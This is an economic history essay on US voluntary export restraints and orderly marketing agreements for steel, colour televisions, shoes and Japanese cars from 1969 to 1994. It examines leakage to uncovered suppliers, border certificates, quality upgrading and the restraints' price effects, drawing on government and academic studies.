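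The year 1973 is a useful check on estimates of the restraint's effect. World demand was booming, the dollar had fallen, and steel sold for more in Europe than in the United States. The covered producers left 2.6 million tons of their ceiling unused. Officials and both industries told GAO that the restraint had no practical effect that year, yet Jondrow and Takacs estimate that it kept out more than 7 million tons. Tsao's estimate is much smaller but is also hard to reconcile with the ceiling. Tsao calculates that without any restraint the covered producers would have shipped 13.0 million tons, which is less than the ceiling of 14.75 million, so the overall ceiling cannot have held them back, although the limits on particular products might have.

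Tsao's figures can also be used to estimate leakage, the share of the cut in covered producers' shipments that other suppliers replaced. In 1971 the restraint reduced covered producers' shipments by an estimated 5.45 million tons and total imports by 5.24 million. Other suppliers therefore added 0.21 million tons because of the restraint, a leakage rate of 4 percent. If the restraint instead caused the whole 1.4 million tons that uncovered suppliers shipped beyond what was expected, the rate was about 26 percent. The true rate is probably between the two, since weak demand elsewhere would have sent some of that steel to the United States anyway. The same calculation gives negative rates for 1969 and 1973, which make little economic sense and show how error-prone these small differences are.

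### The Consumers Union case

Consumers Union, an American consumer organisation, sued the State Department and the steelmakers over the 1972 letters. It initially claimed that the producers' joint limits violated the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, and that the State Department had bypassed the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which let the president negotiate import limits only after a public investigation.

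Consumers Union then dropped the antitrust claim. The trial judge nevertheless declared in 1973 that the president could not exempt the arrangement from antitrust law, and said there were "very serious questions" about its legality. The appeal court struck out the declaration because the claim had been dropped. No court in the case decided whether the steelmakers had broken antitrust law.

The government won the remaining claim by two votes to one. McGowan reasoned that the letters bound nobody, since the government had no sanctions to apply and had never refused entry to an excess shipment. In his view, a president who tells foreign companies how much steel is tolerable is giving them a warning, and Congress had set procedures only for restrictions with the force of law.

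Judge Leventhal, dissenting, thought this unrealistic. Foreign firms do not give up sales without getting something in return, and these had negotiated exact tonnages on the stated assumption that the United States would take no unilateral action against their steel. The government could also punish a breach without going to court, for instance by cutting aid to the country concerned. Congress had required public procedures so that affected parties, including steel buyers, could object, but the State Department had settled the matter after consulting the steel industry.

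Leventhal better describes how the bargain worked, but under the majority's ruling, the restraint was lawful because the government could not enforce it. An administration that wanted customs to stop excess steel would need authority from Congress. Congress had given that authority for textiles in the Agricultural Act of 1956, but not for steel.

### Certificates at the border

Border enforcement began in October 1982 under a new arrangement with the European Community. In return, the Commerce Department ended a set of cases that could have led to extra duties on subsidised or underpriced European steel. *The Effects of Restraining U.S. Steel Imports* (Mendez, Fulcher and colleagues, 1985) explains how the arrangement worked. Community officials issued an export licence and a certificate for each covered shipment, and the steel could not enter the United States without the certificate. Officials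 from the two sides met regularly to review the import figures. The arrangement capped imports from the Community in each of ten product groups at a share of American consumption, ranging from 2.2 percent for tin plate to 21.85 percent for sheet piling.

In January 1984 Bethlehem Steel and the steelworkers' union asked for protection against imports from all countries. The Trade Commission found injury in product lines that made up about 70 percent of the industry's shipments, and recommended quotas and tariffs. President Reagan rejected both in September as contrary to the national economic interest, but in the same decision he ordered his trade representative to negotiate limits with the countries whose exports had surged.

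Congress supplied the missing authority in the Steel Import Stabilization Act, part of the Trade and Tariff Act of 1984. The steel act let the president enforce the negotiated limits at the border, including by having customs refuse steel without an export certificate. This power lasted until 1 October 1989.

By August 1985 the United States had reached agreements with 14 more countries. Japan received 5.8 percent of the American market, South Korea 1.9 percent and Brazil 0.8 percent. Others, such as Romania and Venezuela, received fixed tonnages. The programme eventually included 21 agreements covering 29 countries, according to GAO's *Administration of Short Supply in Steel Import Restraint Agreements* (1989).

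The administration aimed to cut imports of finished steel to 18.5 percent of the market. The shares and tonnages of the 14 countries came to a little over 11 percent, and the Community's allowance from 1986 was about 5.5 percent. Together they took up about 17 percent, leaving one and a half points for all suppliers outside the agreements. Canada, which still had no agreement, had shipped almost that much in 1971.

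In the first eight months of 1985 imports took 25.5 percent of the market. Including the programme's separate allowance for semi-finished steel raises the comparable target to about 20 percent, which slightly narrows the gap. The import figure also dates from a period when negotiators were still completing the agreements. Foreign producers had a very strong incentive to sell in the United States at the time. Mendez and colleagues found that early in 1985 steel cost 25 to 56 percent more there than in the producers' home markets.

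Later evidence suggests that the ceilings did begin to limit imports. American manufacturers who could not get the steel they needed could petition the Commerce Department for extra imports. By the end of 1988 they had filed 161 petitions, and GAO reports that the department approved 94 of them, letting in 1.4 million additional tons. Few companies would have petitioned if covered suppliers had been free to ship more. The additional steel was less than 2 percent of what the programme's target would have admitted over the period.

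In July 1989, President Bush announced that the restraints would continue for another two and a half years. The power to enforce them was about to lapse, and Congress took up a bill to implement the extension (Senate Finance Committee, *Steel Trade Liberalization Program Implementation Act*, 1989). Mascola and Toth, in a Trade Commission review, list new agreements with 16 countries and the European Community, lasting until 31 March 1992. South Africa was the only earlier partner without a new agreement, because American sanctions against apartheid already barred most of its steel.

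### The limits of a certificate

The clearest sign that certificates worked comes from 1984, when imports surged as they had in 1971. Total steel imports rose from 19 million tons to 26 million, but European producers' shipments of covered products fell from 3.8 million tons to 3.4 million. In 1971, the covered European producers had joined the surge and exceeded their ceiling. By 1984, a steelmaker that felt released from its promise could no longer do this, because customs would not admit the steel without a certificate. Certificates were not the only difference, however. European producers were closing mills in the early 1980s, and Mendez and colleagues calculate that the 1982 limits would have cut the Community's covered exports by less than 8 percent if applied to 1981 trade.

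An export certificate controls exporting firms better than it controls the government that issues it. If Community officials had issued too many certificates, each shipment would still have arrived with valid papers. The Americans would have had to notice the excess in the import figures and raise it at a meeting, so in this respect the second programme depended on consultation, as the first had.

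Certificates did not limit steel that the agreements left out. Between 1981 and 1983 the Community's covered shipments fell by 0.4 million tons, while the rest of the world's shipments of the same products rose by 2.1 million. The implied leakage rate of about 500 percent is no more believable than the similar figure for Japanese cotton, since other countries were adding capacity anyway. Still, shipments clearly shifted toward other suppliers, and Mendez and colleagues conclude that these suppliers outweighed any cut by the Community. The Community's own exports of uncovered products also grew. The United States responded in 1985 with limits on pipes and tubes and on 11 further product groups, and the agreement that took effect in 1986 covered 33 groups, up from ten in the first.

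Steel could also enter the United States inside other goods. A foreign factory could buy steel at world prices, make it into bearings or machinery, and ship the product to the United States without a steel certificate. American factories paid more for the same steel. Mendez and colleagues projected that the programme, if it met its target, would raise American steel prices by 2.9 percent and cost American exporters $15.7 billion in sales by September 1989. Bearing makers said that more expensive imported steel might push more of their production abroad, and a major exporter of steel drums had recently considered opening a plant overseas.

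## Colour televisions and shoes, 1977 to 1982

Countries outside the steel restraint could replace the missing steel only if they had mills and skilled workers. Colour televisions and shoes required less plant and skilled labour to make. In 1977 the United States negotiated orderly marketing agreements on televisions with Japan and on shoes with Taiwan and South Korea, and other countries soon exported more of both products to the American market.

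The Trade Act of 1974 had made such agreements easier to get because it no longer required an industry to attribute its troubles to an earlier tariff cut. *Safeguards*, Reynolds's history of American escape-clause law, counts 29 industry investigations between 1962 and 1974, only five of which led to protection.

### Japan's television ceiling

The American company RCA licensed its colour technology to Japanese firms in 1960. Japan's shipments of colour sets to the United States grew from 33,000 in 1965 to 613,000 in 1968. In 1970 the Treasury ruled that Japanese firms were selling sets below fair value, which exposed them to extra duties, but shipments still reached 2.53 million in 1976. That year a group of unions and six American manufacturers asked for protection, and the Trade Commission found that imports were causing serious injury.

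The steel restraint had been based on letters from trade associations, whereas the television agreement was between governments. Its text, published as *Japan-United States* (1977), consists of diplomatic notes, minutes and understandings dated 20 May. From 1 July 1977, Japan was to limit its exports to the United States to 1.75 million sets a year for three years. At most 1.56 million of these could be complete sets, 38 percent fewer than in 1976. The remaining 190,000 were for incomplete sets and certain subassemblies. Without a limit on those, a manufacturer could have shipped almost-finished sets and completed them in the United States.

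Japan's government administered the ceiling. Tsao explains that a president would generally also proclaim an import quota at the agreed level, so this kind of agreement had the legal backing that the first steel programme lacked. In the first year Japan shipped about 1.6 million complete sets, close to its limit.

### Working out the leakage

Total imports of colour sets rose anyway.

| Colour sets imported by the United States | 1977 | 1978 | Change |
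|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 321,941 | 624,456 | +302,515 |
| South Korea | 96,474 | 436,885 | +340,411 |
| All other sources, chiefly Japan | 2,120,281 | 1,713,515 | −406,766 |
| Total | 2,538,696 | 2,774,856 | +236,160 |

Taiwan and South Korea together gained 642,926 sets, while everyone else lost 406,766. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a leakage rate of 158 percent. Taken literally, this rate means that the two countries replaced every missing set and added more than half as many again.

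A restraint could in theory have that result, because, as Tsao notes, total imports might rise if producers in the outside country become cheaper as they grow. But the high rate here is probably due more to the choice of years. The ceiling began in the middle of 1977, so the 1977 figures already include six months of restraint, and measuring from them understates how far Japan's shipments fell. Japan shipped about 930,000 fewer sets in the first year of the agreement than in 1976. The same gain by Taiwan and South Korea is 69 percent of that fall, although this leaves out any change in their shipments between 1976 and 1977.

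Some of their growth would also have happened without the agreement, because both countries were building up electronics industries. Tsao estimates that the agreement reduced total imports by 344,100 sets in its first year. If Japan would otherwise have kept shipping at its 1976 rate, other suppliers replaced the remaining 586,000 of the 930,000 sets, or 63 percent. This is close to 69 percent, but both calculations rely on the same assumption about Japan's exports. If 1976 was an unusually good year for Japanese exporters, the true cut was smaller and both rates are wrong.

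### More agreements, and factories in the United States

Japan's government complained about the extra sets from Taiwan and South Korea, citing the terms of its agreement. It had a financial reason to complain, because outside suppliers hold down the price in the restricted market and so reduce the quota rent on what the restrained exporters still sell. In the earlier bicycle example, if outside makers kept the price at $215 instead of $230, the rent on 80,000 bicycles would fall from $2.4 million to $1.2 million.

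In December 1978 the United States negotiated agreements with Taiwan and South Korea, which took effect in February 1979. By then Japan was exporting less than its own agreement allowed. It shipped 952,396 complete sets in the second year of that agreement, or 59.3 percent of its allowance, and used 24.5 percent in the third.

One likely reason is that Japanese companies were expanding their factories in the United States. Tsao reports that these factories got most of their parts from Japan. The ceiling covered certain subassemblies but not every component, so the companies could sell Americans sets made mostly of Japanese parts without those sets counting as complete sets under the ceiling. A leakage rate based on imports of complete sets also excludes sets assembled in American factories. Japanese carmakers would turn to production abroad in the same way in the 1980s.

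These factories counted as domestic producers in American statistics. Output in the United States rose from 5.9 million sets in 1976 to 10.7 million in 1980, and foreign-owned firms increased their share of the market. Tsao credits the agreements with about 963,000 of the sets produced over three years, but does not separate American-owned from Japanese-owned factories. The estimate therefore does not measure how much of the benefit went to the companies that had asked for protection.

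The factories also complicate Tsao's estimates that the agreements cut imports by 344,100 sets in the first year, 621,300 in the second and 147,900 in the third. The largest estimate is for the second year, when Japan exported about 650,000 fewer sets than its limit allowed, and Taiwan and South Korea had no limits for the first seven months. Tsao used MacPhee's method, which attributes any shortfall from trend to the restraint, but the new factories probably caused some of the second-year shortfall. The agreement may have encouraged Japanese companies to build those factories, which Tsao mentions but does not test.

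In May 1980 the Trade Commission advised the president that American producers would suffer little, if any, harm if Japan's limit ended, but would be hurt if the limits on Taiwan and South Korea ended. The president let the agreement with Japan, the original target, expire that June. He extended the agreements with Taiwan and South Korea, the countries that had replaced Japan, to 30 June 1982.

Imports recovered in 1981, when importers filled orders for 1.4 million sets, up from 819,000 in 1980, according to the US International Trade Commission. The end of Japan's ceiling does not obviously explain the increase, because Japan had been exporting only a quarter of what the ceiling allowed.

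### Shoes from Taiwan and South Korea

The shoe agreements covered "nonrubber" footwear, which included leather, plastic and fibre shoes. American imports doubled from 181.5 million pairs in 1968 to 370 million in 1976, when they made up 47 percent of consumption, according to *Nonrubber Footwear*, a Trade Commission statistical report (Burns 1981). President Ford refused to restrict them in 1976. In February 1977, the Commission recommended a higher tariff on imports above a set quantity. President Carter rejected that as inflationary and ordered negotiations with Taiwan and South Korea instead. The resulting agreements ran from 28 June 1977 to 30 June 1981.

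Each country had separate quotas for different kinds of shoe. Some categories were defined by material, so when the vinyl quota was full, a Taiwanese factory could switch to another material if that category had room. The agreements also let exporters move a limited amount of quota between categories, usually 10 or 15 percent, and carry unused quota forward. South Korea left much of its quota for non-athletic leather shoes unused for most of the period. It exported mainly athletic shoes and could transfer only part of the spare leather quota to them. South Korea could therefore ship fewer of the shoes Americans wanted than its total quota implied.

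Average shoe values rose faster for the covered suppliers, Taiwan and South Korea, than for others. Between 1978 and 1980 the average value of a pair rose by 30 percent for Taiwan, to $4.31, and by 27 percent for South Korea, to $7.09. The average for all other suppliers rose by 15 percent. Product upgrading and quota rent would both produce such a gap, and the averages cannot separate the two effects. Quota prices might have separated them, as they did for Hong Kong textiles, but Taiwan and South Korea banned transfers of export quota. Tsao quotes a description of the quota market in both countries as "an open secret", but because the market was illegal, there are no official records of its prices.

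Total imports hardly changed in the first 18 months of the agreements and then rose. The country figures in Burns begin in 1978, so they show shifts between suppliers under the agreements but not the initial effect.

| US nonrubber shoe imports, million pairs | 1978 | 1979 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 117.2 | 124.9 | 144.0 |
| South Korea | 30.6 | 24.4 | 37.1 |
| Hong Kong | 28.3 | 22.1 | 20.8 |
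| Philippines, Singapore and Thailand | 11.2 | 21.6 | 20.6 |
| Italy | 62.9 | 97.1 | 46.2 |
| All other suppliers | 123.3 | 114.5 | 97.1 |
| Total | 373.5 | 404.6 | 365.7 |

Countries not covered by the agreements shipped 29.6 million more pairs in 1979 than in 1978. This is weak evidence that they filled the gap left by the restrictions, because Italy accounted for more than all of the increase and its shoes were poor substitutes for most of what Taiwan sold. Italian shoes averaged $8.11 a pair in 1979, more than twice the Taiwanese price. Italy's shipments then fell by half in 1980, while the ceilings on Taiwan and South Korea were still in force. Fashion or exchange rates may explain the rise and fall in Italian shipments better than the agreements do.

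The Philippines, Singapore and Thailand are more likely sources of replacement shoes. Their shoes cost between $1.35 and $2.63 a pair in 1979. Their combined shipments almost doubled that year, but the increase was only 10.4 million pairs, less than 3 percent of American imports.

Tsao concludes that growth elsewhere largely offset the limits on Taiwan and South Korea, but still estimates that the agreements kept out 87.9 million pairs between 1977 and 1979. The estimate for 1977 is 31.8 million pairs, slightly more than for 1978, although the agreements were in force for only half of 1977. MacPhee's method is probably the cause again, because it also counts a shortfall that began before the restraint.

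The Commission's staff expected a larger effect if the agreements continued. *Nonrubber Footwear* (Coombs, Burns and colleagues, 1981), a report on whether to extend them, projected imports of 382 million pairs in the year to June 1984 with the agreements and 433 million without, a difference of 12 percent. The staff reasoned that Taiwan and South Korea could expand production quickly once the limits ended, because shoemaking needs much labour and little capital. By the same reasoning, competitors not covered by the agreements could expand quickly while the limits lasted. The projection also assumes that Americans would buy the same number of shoes either way, so that American factories would replace every pair kept out.

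The Commission recommended keeping most of Taiwan's limits for two more years and dropping South Korea's. President Reagan let both agreements expire.

### Hong Kong's certificates

*Hong Kong External Trade* (1978), a confidential British government memo, described a "massive increase" in Hong Kong's shoe sales to the United States and attributed it almost entirely to Taiwanese manufacturers, who were sending part-finished shoes to Hong Kong to be completed and exported. Hong Kong's shoe exports were not capped, so the finished pairs entered the United States without counting against Taiwan's quota.

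In 1978 Hong Kong agreed to license all its exports of nonrubber footwear and to issue a certificate of origin for every shipment to the United States. The certificate showed only that the shoes originated in Hong Kong and, unlike an export certificate, did not count them against a ceiling. Shoes that had arrived part-finished from Taiwan did not qualify under Hong Kong's definition of origin. The United States later changed its own origin rules to stop a similar trade in sweaters.

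Hong Kong had never before agreed to regulate trade in anything but textiles, and it gained no quota rent from the arrangement. Mills, the Hong Kong trade official who had negotiated it, called it an expedient solution to a genuine problem. The memo's author thought Hong Kong also had a domestic motive, because its own shoemakers were pressing the government to act against Taiwanese competition. If so, the United States was fortunate that an industry in the transit territory shared its aim.

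The trade figures are consistent with the certificates having worked. Hong Kong's shipments fell by 22 percent in 1979 and by another 6 percent in 1980. But in 1979 the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand together gained more than the 6.2 million pairs that Hong Kong lost. Singapore's shipments rose from 1.2 million pairs to 5.6 million, at an average price close to Hong Kong's, and then nearly halved in 1980. Taiwanese manufacturers may have moved their finishing work there, or Singapore's own factories may have won the orders, and import totals cannot show which. Hong Kong's shipments also rose by 50 percent between the first quarter of 1980 and the first quarter of 1981, which could mean either that local production recovered or that exporters found a new way around the certificates.

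### Which restraints reduced imports most

Tsao puts the overall reduction in imports at 20.1 percent for steel, 7.7 percent for shoes and 3.7 percent for televisions. The television figure does not match the study's own estimates. A reduction of 1.11 million sets over three years would be 3.7 percent of about 30 million, roughly the number of colour televisions Americans bought from all sources in that time, and imports were far smaller. The steel and shoe percentages are shares of actual imports.

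| Restraint | Estimated reduction in imports | Published percentage | Share of actual imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, 1969-74 | 19.0 million tons | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| Televisions, July 1977 to June 1980 | 1.11 million sets | 3.7% | at least 13% |
| Shoes, 1977-79 | 87.9 million pairs | 7.7% | 7.7% |

The 13 percent figure is based on television imports staying at their 1978 level of 2.77 million for all three years. Imports fell sharply in 1979 and 1980, so the true share was higher.

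Tsao attributes the differences to how easily countries outside the restraints could replace the restrained goods. Steel requires more capital equipment and skilled labour than televisions or shoes, so fewer of these countries could expand production quickly. The corrected figures fit this explanation better than the published ones. Shoes, which a country with cheap labour could make with little investment, show the smallest reduction, and televisions fall between shoes and steel.

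A rival explanation is that the restraints covered different shares of the trade. The steel restraint initially covered about 80 percent of imports, according to the Congressional Budget Office (1986), and Japan supplied most imported televisions. In 1978 Taiwan and South Korea supplied only 40 percent of imported shoes. Even if no other country had increased its shipments, a limit on 40 percent of imports would have had less effect on the total than an equally strict limit on 80 percent. Three cases are too few to tell how much each explanation contributes.

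The estimates also rest on different methods. For steel, Tsao built a model of the market instead of using MacPhee's projection. In 1969, the only year both estimated for steel, MacPhee's figure was larger, so using one method throughout might have widened the gap between steel and the others. But the Congressional Budget Office thinks the steel restraint did less than it appeared to. It attributes most of the fall in steel imports in 1969 to American buyers using up stocks they had built before an expected strike.

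Products also do not stay hard to replace. The Congressional Budget Office observed that by 1986 developing countries had doubled their steel output since 1973, and that the technology for an efficient mill was readily available. American shoemakers had once asked for limits on just two countries, but by the mid-1980s they wanted quotas on more than 70, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Restricting Shoe Imports*.

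## Japanese cars in the United States, 1981 to 1994

In 1981 Japan's government capped car exports to the United States, and for six years exporters shipped almost exactly as many cars as the cap allowed. Suppliers the cap didn't cover took little of the market. Japanese companies adapted by shipping more expensive models and building cars in American factories. Economists still disagree about when the cap raised prices.

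### How Japan came to volunteer

After fuel prices jumped in 1979, American buyers turned to small, economical cars. Japanese companies made these well, and American companies made too few of them. A recession then cut car sales overall. General Motors, Ford and Chrysler together lost $4.2 billion in 1980, and Ford and the United Auto Workers union petitioned the International Trade Commission for protection. In November the Commission found that the recession had hurt the industry more than imports had and rejected the petition by three votes to two, which ruled out an orderly marketing agreement.

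A case study from George Washington University describes how the Reagan administration obtained an export restraint without formally asking for one. In February 1981, Senators Danforth and Bentsen introduced a bill to limit imports of Japanese cars to 1.6 million a year for three years. At the end of April, William Brock, the US trade representative, went to Tokyo with instructions not to suggest a number. Rokusuke Tanaka, Japan's trade minister, offered a ceiling of 1.7 million for one year. Brock telephoned senators and warned that the offer might not stop the bill. The next day Tanaka offered tighter terms, and Brock said the bill was dead.

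On 1 May 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ceiling of 1.68 million cars for the year from April 1981, 7.7 percent below the previous year's exports. It later added limits of 82,500 on utility vehicles and 70,000 on exports to Puerto Rico. The ministry had promised to end the restraint by March 1984, but pressure from Congress continued, and the ministry set a ceiling of 1.85 million cars for a fourth year.

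In March 1985 President Reagan announced that the United States no longer wanted the restraint, but Japan kept one and raised the ceiling to 2.3 million cars. Some members of Congress thought the new ceiling was no restraint at all, and Congress passed a resolution calling for retaliation (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The threat that had led to the restraint therefore continued after the president stopped supporting it.

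*Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles* (Levinsohn, Berry and Pakes, 1999) compares American import records with the full ceiling, which includes utility vehicles and Puerto Rico. The last column below gives the number of cars that Japanese companies built in the United States, from Atsumi's *A review of Japanese voluntary export restraint (VER) on automobiles* (2017).

| Year from April | Full ceiling, thousands | Imports, thousands | Imports as share of ceiling | Built in the US (calendar year), thousands |
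|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 1,833 | 1,833 | 100.0% | 0 |
| 1982 | 1,833 | 1,831 | 99.9% | 2 |
| 1983 | 1,833 | 1,852 | 101.0% | 55 |
| 1984 | 2,016 | 2,031 | 100.8% | 139 |
| 1985 | 2,506 | 2,605 | 104.0% | 254 |
| 1986 | 2,506 | 2,519 | 100.5% | 509 |
| 1987 | 2,506 | 2,377 | 94.9% | 633 |
| 1988 | 2,506 | 2,115 | 84.4% | 794 |
| 1989 | 2,506 | 2,016 | 80.4% | 1,131 |
| 1990 | 2,506 | 1,912 | 76.3% | 1,320 |

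Atsumi concludes that the Japanese carmakers complied with the limits every year. The only apparent exception is a 4 percent excess in 1985, but the Americans counted cars when they reached the United States, and Japan's limit applied to cars when they were shipped.

### Dividing the quota among the makers

According to Toyota's *U.S. Sales Structure Strengthened amid Voluntary Restraints*, the ministry gave each company a quota based on its exports in 1979 and 1980 and checked its export figures every month under Japan's trade control law. Carmakers ran much less legal risk by following their government's orders than by agreeing on the quotas among themselves, which might have broken American antitrust law, so a ministry official went to Washington in April 1981 to get the Justice Department's advice.

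The limits were also easier to police than those on textiles. Eight companies made nearly all of Japan's car exports, whereas Hong Kong had thousands of textile quota holders, and a Japanese car is hard to pass off as another country's product. Yet the ministry's authority alone probably does not explain the compliance. The carmakers had a history of ignoring its guidance, and Toyota's *Japan, U.S. Agree on Voluntary Restraints on Exports* records that the industry had wanted to wait until autumn before any action.

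Quota rent made the restraint easier to accept. Robert Crandall, an economist at the Brookings Institution, estimated that the restraint added as much as $3 billion to Japanese carmakers' profits in 1984. The monthly checks still mattered because any one company could have gained by exceeding its quota.

Basing quotas on past exports again favoured established sellers. In 1985 General Motors was importing 17,000 cars a year from Suzuki and 29,500 from Isuzu, and wanted to raise those numbers to 80,000 and 200,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan's Trade Barriers Stir Congress to Anger*. Chrysler wanted to raise its imports from Mitsubishi from 87,500 to 287,500. In 1991 Isuzu was still complaining bitterly about its quota, and by then Toyota was complaining too. The president of Nissan, who also led the industry's association, supported another extension (Los Angeles Times, 1991).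 Aizcorbe (2007), in *Japanese exchange rates, export restraints, and auto prices in the 1980s*, considers it impossible to know how the quota was fully divided among companies.

### Why a ceiling on units favours dearer cars

Suppose Japan exports 50,000 basic cars at $5,000 each and 50,000 luxury cars at $10,000 each, prices that just cover costs and a normal profit. A ceiling then cuts total exports to 90,000. Each car uses one unit of quota, whatever its price, so the right to export is worth the same for both models. If scarcity makes that right worth $1,000, the price of the basic car rises to $6,000 and that of the luxury car to $11,000. If luxury cars earned more than $1,000 above cost, makers would ship more of them until the price fell.

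The basic car now costs 20 percent more and the luxury car only 10 percent more, so some buyers switch to the luxury model. If the makers ship 36,000 basic and 54,000 luxury cars, the number of cars has fallen by 10 percent, but their value at the old prices has fallen by only 4 percent, from $750 million to $720 million. A 20 percent tariff would have raised both prices by the same percentage, so buyers would not have had this reason to switch.

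Feenstra (1984), in *Voluntary Export Restraint in U.S. Autos, 1980-81*, tested this prediction on 22 Japanese models. He used a regression to estimate how list prices varied with length, weight, horsepower, fuel economy and equipment such as air conditioning. He measured each car's quality by the price the regression predicted from its features. He then compared Japanese cars with small American ones to exclude price rises that would have happened without the restraint.

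| Change from 1980 to 1981 | Japanese imports | Small American cars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average list price | 19.8% | 11.4% | 8.4 points |
| Part due to higher quality | 6.0% | 0.7% | 5.3 points |
| Remainder | 13.8% | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

On these figures, higher quality accounts for about two-thirds of the price rise that Feenstra attributes to the restraint, and scarcity for the other third. Scarcity cost American buyers about $330 million in 1981. If Feenstra had ignored quality, the estimate of that cost would have exceeded $900 million.

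The split depends on small American cars being a fair benchmark. If the restraint let their makers raise prices too, the comparison understates its effect. The smaller loss also assumes that buyers valued the extra features at the prices the regression gave them, but someone who wanted a basic car and had to pay for air conditioning did not get full value for the extra money.

The evidence on individual models fits the theory well. Imports of the Toyota Cressida and the Datsun 810 Maxima, two of the three most expensive models in 1980, grew faster than those of any other established model. The Maxima had become heavier and gained air conditioning and an automatic transmission as standard. Models under $7,000 showed no clear pattern. According to Atsumi's summary, Feenstra later found the same shift towards larger and more powerful cars in data up to 1985.

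Subcompacts fell from 66.8 percent of sales by four leading Japanese makers in 1980 to 48.4 percent in 1984, according to *A Review of Recent Developments in the U.S. Automobile Industry*, a Trade Commission report (McElroy, Creamer and Workman, 1985). The restraint does not explain all of this decline, because fuel was getting cheaper and American buyers were moving to larger domestic cars as well. The sales figures also include Honda Accords built in Ohio, which the ceiling did not cover.

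Even in 1981, upgrading more than offset the fall in numbers. In Feenstra's sample, the number of Japanese cars fell 3.3 percent from 1980, but the number multiplied by average quality rose almost 3 percent. Similarly, a limit on the number of chips would not limit total computing capability unless it also restricted each chip's performance, as performance thresholds do.

### When the ceiling raised prices

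To estimate the restraint's effect on prices, McElroy and colleagues first projected how many cars Japan would have sold without it. They assumed that Japan's market share would have grown from 21 percent in 1980 to 28 percent in 1984, which implies that the ceiling kept out a million cars in 1984. They then calculated how much prices had to rise to discourage that many buyers. Crandall's estimate of the price increase was higher, at $1,500 to $2,500 a car in mid-1984.

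Levinsohn and colleagues instead modelled demand, costs and pricing for individual car models sold between 1971 and 1990. Their method treats the restraint as a hidden tax, as Rysman explains in *Structural Econometrics in Industrial Organization* (2009). If Japanese makers priced their cars further above cost than demand and competition would justify, they attribute the excess to the restraint.

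| Dollars per Japanese car | McElroy and colleagues: price increase | Levinsohn and colleagues: hidden tax | Standard error of hidden tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 185 | −85 | 187 |
| 1982 | 359 | −22 | 228 |
| 1983 | 831 | 1 | 248 |
| 1984 | 1,338 | 403 | 245 |
| 1985 | no estimate | 361 | 303 |
| 1986 | no estimate | 675 | 307 |
| 1987 | no estimate | 1,558 | 353 |
| 1988 | no estimate | 1,490 | 379 |
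| 1989 | no estimate | 1,277 | 458 |
| 1990 | no estimate | 1,063 | 469 |

The standard error measures the uncertainty of each estimate. If the model is right, the true value is unlikely to be more than two standard errors from the estimate. The two studies are therefore compatible for 1981 and 1982 but not for 1983 and 1984. They also measure somewhat different things, since McElroy and colleagues count part of the shift to more expensive models as a price increase, while Levinsohn and colleagues adjust for each car's features.

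Levinsohn and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the limit held back Japanese carmakers in the early years, even though they exported as many cars as it allowed. Demand was weak in 1981, when banks' prime lending rate reached almost 19 percent, and dealers reportedly had large stocks of Japanese cars. Companies also had a reason to fill their quotas even when sales were slow, because the ministry based allocations partly on market share and a company that shipped less might receive a smaller quota later.

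Those reasons are less convincing for late 1983. Dealers normally try to hold enough cars for 60 days of sales, but McElroy and colleagues found that stocks of Japanese cars had stayed below 30 days' worth since July 1983. One Washington-area dealer charged $11,955 for a Toyota Corolla with a list price of $9,505. Buyers were evidently competing for scarce cars, and a study that relied on list prices would have missed the dealer's share of the quota rent.

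The estimates for the late 1980s are harder to accept, because the hidden tax is largest from 1987 to 1990, when imports were 5 to 24 percent below the ceiling. Individual quotas might still have held back some companies, such as Isuzu, while others had unused quota, but that doesn't seem enough to explain an effect of more than $1,000 on the average Japanese car.

Aizcorbe's study points to another cause, the exchange rate. The dollar lost about half its value against the yen between 1985 and 1988, which raised the dollar cost of selling Japanese cars in America. If a binding ceiling fixes the number of cars, such a cost increase should not change their price, because the limited supply already determines it. Without a binding ceiling, Japanese cars become more expensive, and makers of competing American cars can raise their prices too.

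Aizcorbe looked for this effect in the prices of 61 American models. From 1986, a stronger yen significantly raised the prices of 27 models and lowered those of only four, so the ceiling was probably not binding. The results for the years before 1986 were inconclusive.

Levinsohn and colleagues, by contrast, were surprised to find that exchange rates had almost no effect on Japanese makers' costs. If their model understated the yen's effect, some of the price increases they attributed to the restraint may have been due to the yen.

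Their totals up to 1990 are therefore more uncertain than their wide margins of error suggest. They estimate that the restraint raised American carmakers' profits by about $10 billion and cost consumers about $13 billion. That is a net American loss of about $3 billion, but the standard error is $7.5 billion, so the true result could have been a gain. They estimate that a tariff, which would have kept the quota rent in the United States, would have raised American welfare by $8.3 billion, with a standard error just as large.

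### Outside suppliers and American factories

Lawful supply from third countries had replaced many Japanese televisions, but it mattered much less for cars. Sales of Volkswagen, Volvo, BMW and Saab imports rose by 45 percent between 1982 and 1984, to 301,000. The whole market grew by 30 percent, so these companies sold only about 30,000 more cars than if they had kept pace with it. European makers profited mostly from higher prices. Atsumi cites an estimate by Dinopoulos and Kreinin that these higher prices cost the United States $3.4 billion in 1984, more than the $2.4 billion it lost to Japan.

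Toyota also promoted its small trucks, which the ceiling did not cover, although they faced a 25 percent tariff. But Japanese carmakers mainly got around the restraint by building cars in the United States, as television makers had done with their sets. Honda began building cars in Ohio in 1982, Toyota opened a joint plant with General Motors in 1984, and Nissan started making cars in 1985. By the end of 1989, Mazda, Mitsubishi, Subaru and Isuzu were producing in the United States too.

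In 1990 Japanese companies exported 1.88 million cars to the United States and built another 1.32 million there. The total of 3.20 million was 76 percent more than they had exported in 1980, the last full year before the restraint. Some of the work that went into these cars was American, since the Los Angeles Times put the domestic content of the American-built cars at 50 to 75 percent in 1991.

The restraint was only one reason Japanese carmakers built factories in the United States. Honda had set up its American manufacturing company in 1978 and Nissan in July 1980, though import limits were already a possibility when they did so. The dollar's later fall made American production more attractive regardless of the export ceiling. City Journal's *Lessons from Protectionism Past* disputes a more favorable account by American Compass, a policy group that credits the restraint with 26,600 new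 assembly jobs. If that count includes Honda's and Nissan's plants, American Compass is crediting the restraint with investments that the companies had begun to prepare before it existed.

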